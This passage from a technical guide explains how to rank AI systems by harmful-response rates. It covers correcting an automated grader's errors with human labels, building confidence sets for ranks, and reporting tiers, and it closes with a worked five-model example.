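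where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. When harm is rare, the false positive rate matters most. With 200 labelled harmless responses per system, uncertainty in the two false positive rates alone gives the 3-point gap between A and B a standard error of 2.2 points. The gap is then only 1.4 standard errors. With 1,000 labels it is 3.0, but this still leaves out the other two terms. Including them, with 2,000 graded responses and 50 labelled harmful ones per system, lowers it to about 2.1.

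The researcher should then ask whether the automated grader is worth using. If people labelled 1,000 random responses from each system and the researcher compared the shares they called harmful, the gap would have a standard error of 0.9 points. Using the same labels to correct the grader would give a standard error of 1.1 points, even with unlimited automatically graded responses. Lee and colleagues found that correction has the greatest advantage over human-only grading when the true rate is near 50% and the grader is accurate. None of the seven automated graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, was accurate enough to beat human-only grading. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

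The earlier sampling plan, with 100 flagged and 300 unflagged responses from each system, makes much better use of the labels. The corrected rate then follows directly:

corrected rate = flagged share × harmful share of flagged + unflagged share × harmful share of unflagged

This gives the 3-point gap a standard error of about 0.9 points, with 400 labels per system instead of 1,000. Lee and colleagues warn that such estimates become biased when the labelled responses contain a different proportion of harmful responses from the rest. This can happen when labels are reused from an older model or attack, and random sampling within each system's flagged and unflagged responses avoids it.

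A common shortcut uses only the first half of the formula, multiplying the observed rate by the grader's precision, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* does for attack success rates. The result is the true rate multiplied by the true positive rate. For A and B it gives 5.4% and 2.7%, which are too low but in the right order. If the grader flagged only 40% of A's harmful responses, the shortcut would give 2.4% for A and 2.7% for B, reversing the order. The second half of the formula corrects this by using the labels on unflagged responses.

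Labelling only the most doubtful verdicts would misstate the error rates, as Crayton's sample of difficult responses did. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) describes a way to find doubtful verdicts without labels, using the judges' uncertainty, their disagreement with the rest of the panel and their sensitivity to changes in the prompt. On Chatbot Arena, the panel's majority was wrong on 34% of all items but on 20% of the half that the method rated least doubtful. The method is therefore useful for deciding which verdicts to review.

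### Estimate the graders and systems together

A single regression can estimate both how strict the graders are and how the systems differ. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois and colleagues illustrate this with an example where a person and an automated grader both score two models' answers to the same 50 questions. Besides the grader, system and interaction terms described earlier, the regression can also account for question difficulty or answer length.

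With many graders, the regression can treat human and automated graders as two groups, each with its own average strictness. It then pulls each grader's estimated strictness towards the group average, most strongly for graders with few verdicts. This helps when several colleagues have each labelled only a small batch.

The regression can also help explain a low agreement statistic. In one of the simulated datasets, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, but it rose substantially after the researchers removed each grader's average strictness from the predicted scores. Most of the disagreement came from constant differences in strictness, which don't change the order of systems.

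Leaving out the grader-by-system term can still produce the wrong order. Suppose the data for A and B contain 2,000 automated verdicts and 400 random human labels per system. A regression with only a grader term and a system term would give the automated verdicts more weight because there are more of them, and would wrongly rank B above A. Adding the grader-by-system term lets the researcher estimate how the systems differ under human grading. That estimate rests mainly on the human labels, so they are still necessary.

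Dubois and colleagues recommend fitting the model with and without a term, comparing how well each version predicts responses left out of the fit, and then checking the term's uncertainty interval. Better prediction alone does not show that a particular grader favours a particular system.

The methods depend on different assumptions:

| Method | What must be true | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | The grader errs as often on the labelled responses as on the system's other responses | Label a random sample, and report both error rates with intervals |
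| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | The grader also has the same error rates on every system | Label responses from every system, which makes separate correction possible |
| Weighting flagged and unflagged responses | The labels are a random sample within each group | Record how the sample was drawn |
| Multiplying by precision | For the order, the grader catches the same share of harm from every system | Label unflagged responses |
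| Regression | The model includes every term that affects the comparison | Compare models, and compare simulated scores with the real ones |

Every method also assumes that the human labels are right, or at least equally wrong on all the systems.

### Turn the gaps into ranks

From the corrected gap between two systems and its standard error, the researcher can estimate the probability that the two are in the right order. If the errors are roughly normal and there was no earlier reason to expect either system to be worse, that probability is about 91% for a gap of 1.4 standard errors and about 98% for a gap of 2.

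These probabilities are enough for someone comparing two systems chosen in advance. A list of ten systems contains 45 pairs, however, and a few are likely to be wrong even if each has a 95% chance of being right. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, developed confidence sets for ranks that allow for this. In a safety ranking where first place means most harmful, the steps would be:

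1. Calculate an interval for the gap between each pair, wide enough that all the intervals are likely to be right together.
2. For each system, count how many others have a clearly higher harmful rate. Its best possible place is that number plus one.
3. Count how many have a clearly lower rate. Its worst possible place is the total number of systems minus that number.

*csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) provides software for computing confidence sets for ranks and applies it to the 2018 PISA mathematics scores of 37 countries. The United Kingdom placed 13th, but its 95% confidence set ran from 7th to 23rd. Twelve countries could have belonged in the top five. Colombia's set contained only last place.

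A simpler method is to resample the requests many times, rank the systems each time and report the range of ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, found that this method fails when systems are tied. In their simulations with ties, the resampled intervals contained the true ranks 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals based on pairwise tests.

Drawing fewer requests in each resample can fix the problem. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Two of its 173 entries tied for first at 79.2%, but each had only about a 30% chance of ranking first in a resample. Thirteen entries had ranges of ranks that all included the same rank, so the team put them all in the top tier.

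Xu and colleagues also estimate that the leading score was 0.9 points too high, because a top score usually reflects some luck. The same effect would make the lowest harmful rate in a safety ranking look too low. Their adjustment accounts for luck in the choice of tasks but not for grader bias, since the resamples reuse the same grader verdicts.

Tiers are often the most informative summary the data support. *SHARP* (2026), an evaluation of social harms, groups models into risk tiers because it cannot separate some closely ranked models. It suggests that users may treat models within a tier as interchangeable if nothing else distinguishes them. That suggestion is too strong, because a small study can put two very different models in the same tier. Users should treat two models as interchangeable only if the interval for the gap between them excludes any difference large enough to matter.

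### Which graders the order should hold for

The width of a confidence set depends on what the researcher treats as a sample. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, ranked 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, using 100 wordings of the prompt. They analyzed the same scores in three ways, with the same average gaps between models each time. The ranks were clearly distinct when they counted every answer as a separate observation, and nearly as distinct when they treated the wordings as a sample. When they treated the subjects as a sample from a larger set, the ranks overlapped, and three models could have ranked fourth.

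Likewise, to claim that other judges would agree on the order, the researcher has to calculate each judge's gap between two systems and treat those gaps as the sample. With three judges, a 95% interval for one pair excludes zero only if the average gap is more than 2.5 times the standard deviation of the gaps. Correcting for ten pairs raises that threshold to about 8 times. With six judges, the threshold for ten pairs falls to about 2 times, provided the judges' biases are independent.

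Correcting the rates with human labels means the automated grader's biases no longer matter much, but the rank order now depends on the people who supplied the labels.

Neuhof and Benjamini also recommend setting a margin below which gaps are too small to matter. With enough requests, a difference of 0.2 points can be statistically clear and still irrelevant to any decision. The researcher should choose the margin before seeing the results.

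### Why one rank correlation is not enough

A rank correlation over all the systems gives little information about whether a grader orders neighbouring systems correctly. Suppose ten systems have a true order, and a grader swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on. Every system is in the wrong place, but Spearman's coefficient is 0.94 because the grader correctly orders all the easier pairs, which are further apart.

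In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) measured this effect for software that scores summaries. They recalculated the correlation between automatic scores and human judgments using only pairs of systems with similar automatic scores. For ROUGE, a measure based on shared words, the correlation was close to zero for pairs that differed by less than half a point. Recent papers had reported an average improvement of half a point, so the high overall correlation provided almost no support for the comparisons researchers were making.

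High correlations between rankings can be good evidence for tiers. *GENSTRAT* (2026) ranks 12 models by their play in strategic games. Rankings that left out one game at a time had an average Kendall's tau of 0.956 with the full ranking. No model left its tier, but some moved by up to three places, so a researcher who reports a correlation should also report agreement on neighbouring pairs.

### From the evidence to a verdict

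The procedure below leads to one of four verdicts. A pair is "resolved" if the interval for the gap lies entirely beyond the smallest difference that matters. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses similar terminology.

1. State what counts as harmful, which graders the order should hold for and the smallest gap that matters.
2. Check that the systems faced the same requests under the same rules, and that the same graders scored them. If each system had its own grader, stop at "no order" unless human labels can correct every rate.
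3. If there are random human labels for every system, correct the rates. If there are only several automated graders, use the variation in their gaps, and claim only that similar graders would agree. If there is one grader and no labels, claim only that this grader ranks the systems this way.
4. Calculate an interval for every pair, allowing for the number of pairs.
5. Choose the verdict from the resolved pairs:

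| Verdict | Condition | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Full order | Every pair is resolved | The complete list |
| Tiers | The systems divide into groups, and every pair from different groups is resolved | The order of the groups, but not the order within them |
| Extremes only | No such division exists, but some pairs are resolved | Those pairs, usually the top against the bottom |
| No order | No pair is resolved | The rates and their uncertainty, without ranks |

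Suppose five models each answer the same 2,000 requests, and one automated grader scores all the responses. The researcher wants to rank the models by harmfulness as trained annotators would judge it, and decides that gaps below 1 point do not matter. Annotators who cannot see the models' names label 100 flagged and 400 unflagged responses from each model, drawn at random:

| Model | Flagged by the grader | Harmful among 100 flagged | Harmful among 400 unflagged | Corrected rate | Standard error |
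|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 32% | 90 | 8 | 30.2% | 1.4 |
| W | 25% | 92 | 20 | 26.8% | 1.4 |
| X | 16% | 60 | 4 | 10.4% | 1.0 |
| Y | 12% | 85 | 8 | 12.0% | 1.0 |
| Z | 6% | 75 | 2 | 5.0% | 0.6 |

Every gap between the raw rates is more than three standard errors, but the grader overstates X's rate by 5.6 points and understates W's by 1.8, so the corrected rates do not support the full order that the raw rates appear to support. V's corrected rate is 0.32 × 90% + 0.68 × 2% = 30.2%.

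Five models make ten pairs, so a 95% interval adjusted for all ten comparisons extends 2.81 standard errors on either side of each gap. The gap between V and W is 3.4 points, with a standard error of 2.0, so its interval includes zero. The interval for X and Y also includes zero, and their corrected rates are in the opposite order from their raw rates. X and Z are the closest pair from different groups. Their gap is 5.5 points, with an interval from 2.2 to 8.7, which lies above the 1-point margin. The remaining seven pairs are also resolved.

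The result is three tiers, with V and W the most harmful, X and Y in the middle, and Z the least harmful. The confidence sets are first to second place for V and W, third to fourth for X and Y, and fifth for Z. The researcher can add that V has about a 96% probability of being more harmful than W. That may be enough for someone who planned to compare only those two, but it does not meet the standard for the whole list.

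The boundary between X and Z also depends on the annotators. If they overstated X's rate by more than 1.2 points relative to Z's, the corrected interval would extend below the margin. A second group of annotators could help check this by labeling some of the same responses from both models.

With a quarter of the labels and the same proportions, X would no longer be resolved from Z. The verdict would still be tiers, but only two, with V and W above X, Y and Z. Y would still be resolved from Z, but X would not be resolved from either. If the evaluation had included only X, Y and Z, with the same intervals, the verdict would have been "extremes only".
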